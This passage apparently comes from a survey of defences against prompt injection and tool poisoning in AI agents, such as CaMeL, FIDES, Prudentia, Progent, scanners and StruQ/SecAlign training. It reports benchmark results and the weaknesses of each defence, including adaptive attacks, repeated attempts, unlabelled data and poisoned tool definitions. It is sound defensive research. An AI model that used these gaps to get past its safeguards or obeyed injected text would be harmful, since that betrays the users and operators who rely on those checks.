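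With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than Prudentia (75.7% against 73.2%) but needed nearly twice as many approvals.

Users see fewer approval requests partly because they can approve data instead of individual actions. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of answering ten separate requests, but a mistaken approval then covers every job in the email. The AgentDojo test doesn't measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop any harmful action they were asked about.

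Prudentia was tested against attacks on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. None succeeded against Prudentia, which also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The tasks suited Prudentia well because the agent only had to comment or vote on a post, and could do so without reading anything a stranger had written.

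*SPA* (2026) extends this approach to agents that keep data from one request to the next. It prepares a complete plan before any tool runs, and stored data keeps its labels when a later request uses it. This could help protect agents against false memories. Its tests showed a trade-off between strong enforcement and useful work.

#### Trusting the labels

The guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia don't cover tool poisoning, because all three assume that tool definitions are trustworthy and that attackers control only the data that tools retrieve. If every definition were labelled untrusted, FIDES's rules would stop the planner from taking any important action without approval, because the planner has to read the definitions before it can plan. These systems therefore need some other way to check tools, such as signatures, fingerprints or human review.

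The labels also have to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally label whatever the user enters as trusted, so a stranger's text becomes trusted if the user pastes it into a message. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

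### Rules for individual tool calls

Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules without changing how the agent plans. A rule might let an agent send money only to accounts the user has named. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it, which isn't possible with CaMeL. The Progent paper reports that the share of successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

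Narisetty and colleagues tested whether this protection would work against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. They ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and averaged the results of three runs. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a standard one, so the lower figure suggests that the researchers' adaptive attack was weak or that the difference was due to chance. They used one handwritten template and say that stronger, automatically optimised attacks remain untested. The result is still encouraging, because an attacker who deceives the model must also find a harmful action that the rules allow. The protection therefore depends heavily on who writes the rules. Progent can have a language model write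 them, and that model could make mistakes.

### Scanners

A scanner checks tool definitions or results for signs of an attack. In the comparison of seven MCP clients, five passed tool definitions to the model without checking them for hostile content.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test such a check. It looked for phrases that resembled instructions, encoded text and descriptions of more than 500 characters. It flagged at least one description in 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44.4%). The search for instruction-like phrases alone produced all of these detections. In the other 25 scenarios, the hostile text was outside the description or didn't match the scanner's patterns.

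The scanner also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, or 7.2%. If false alarms were independent, a server with 12 harmless tools would have a 59% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.072)^12 ≈ 0.59

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool, for instance to advise the model to use it instead. Good documentation often does this, so such a scanner might lead developers to write less helpful descriptions.

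MindGuard, a more sophisticated detector, examines how a model's attention moves between parts of its context. Its reported precision is 94% to 99%, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. It needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't offer through their ordinary interfaces.

The NSA recommends filtering tool results too, because one tool's output can become another's input. It warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still at an early stage and calls for caution with sensitive data. A proxy that reads every message would be a valuable target for attackers.

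### Training models to rank instructions

Model providers train their models to give system messages priority over users' messages, and users' messages priority over text from tools. Researchers have developed training methods, such as StruQ and SecAlign, that teach a model to distinguish instructions from data. These methods need no extra software around the agent and can protect against hostile text from any tool, as long as the text is labelled correctly.

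Early results looked excellent, but most came from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues collect later results from adaptive attackers:

- StruQ failed against about 100% of attacks on one benchmark and 80% to 100% on another.
- SecAlign failed against 88% and 46% on the same two benchmarks.
- In a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences, including both trained models and detectors, adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

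The original tests measured resistance to known attacks, but readers took the results as evidence that the defences would stop real attackers. Detectors had a similar problem. One of them, Attention Tracker, scored perfectly on a standard measure of accuracy but missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark.

Attacks also succeed more often when they are repeated. In adaptive tests on coding tasks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Newer Claude models did much better in similar tests, though those tests may have allowed a different number of attempts. The failures of StruQ and SecAlign show that resisting old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist new ones, but they don't show that training is useless.

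Customers also have little control over this protection. Shaikh and Montaruli note that no provider promises resistance to prompt injection in its contracts, and that a model update could change that resistance. Eight of the 18 models in their study had names without a date, so the same name might later refer to a different version. For a company that relies on a model's training for security, such an update is much like a silent change to a tool.

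### Comparing the defences

The results below come from different models and attacks, so a lower attack rate in one row doesn't mean a better defence. "Points" are percentage points.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Tested effect | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fingerprints | The definition is the one the user approved | Not measured | Consent requests after honest updates | Tools hostile from the start, changed server code, hostile results |
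| Signed definitions (ETDI) | The holder of the provider's key issued this version | Not measured | Key management, repeated approval, wide adoption | Hostile text that the provider signs, changed server code |
| Signed messages | A key holder sent the message recently, and nobody altered or repeated it | Not measured separately | Less than a millisecond, plus certificate checks | Valid messages that request unwanted actions |
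| Origin labels and isolation (AttestMCP) | Sampling requests show their source, and data moves between servers only with permission | Attacks fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, but the paper seems to use the strict setting's result for attacks between servers | 8.3 ms per message; tasks fell from 94.2% to 87.4% with user approval or 61.8% with strict isolation | Hostile content from an approved server, careless approval |
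| Information-flow control | Untrusted data can't choose important actions, apart from stated exceptions | FIDES: 152 successful attacks fell to none; Prudentia: none on WASP | FIDES: about 34 points fewer tasks; CaMeL: 7 points fewer and almost three times the tokens | Poisoned tool definitions, false content, wrong labels |
| Rules for tool calls (Progent) | Calls that break the rules don't run | Attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%; 2.6% in a small adaptive test | Writing and maintaining the rules | Harmful calls that the rules allow |
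| Scanners | Nothing | A simple scanner flagged 20 of 45 attack scenarios | 7.2% of harmless descriptions flagged | Hostile text that doesn't match a known pattern |
| Training on instruction priority | Nothing | Adaptive attacks beat most older defences; newer models resist much better | Dependence on the model's provider | New attacks, repeated attempts, false labels |
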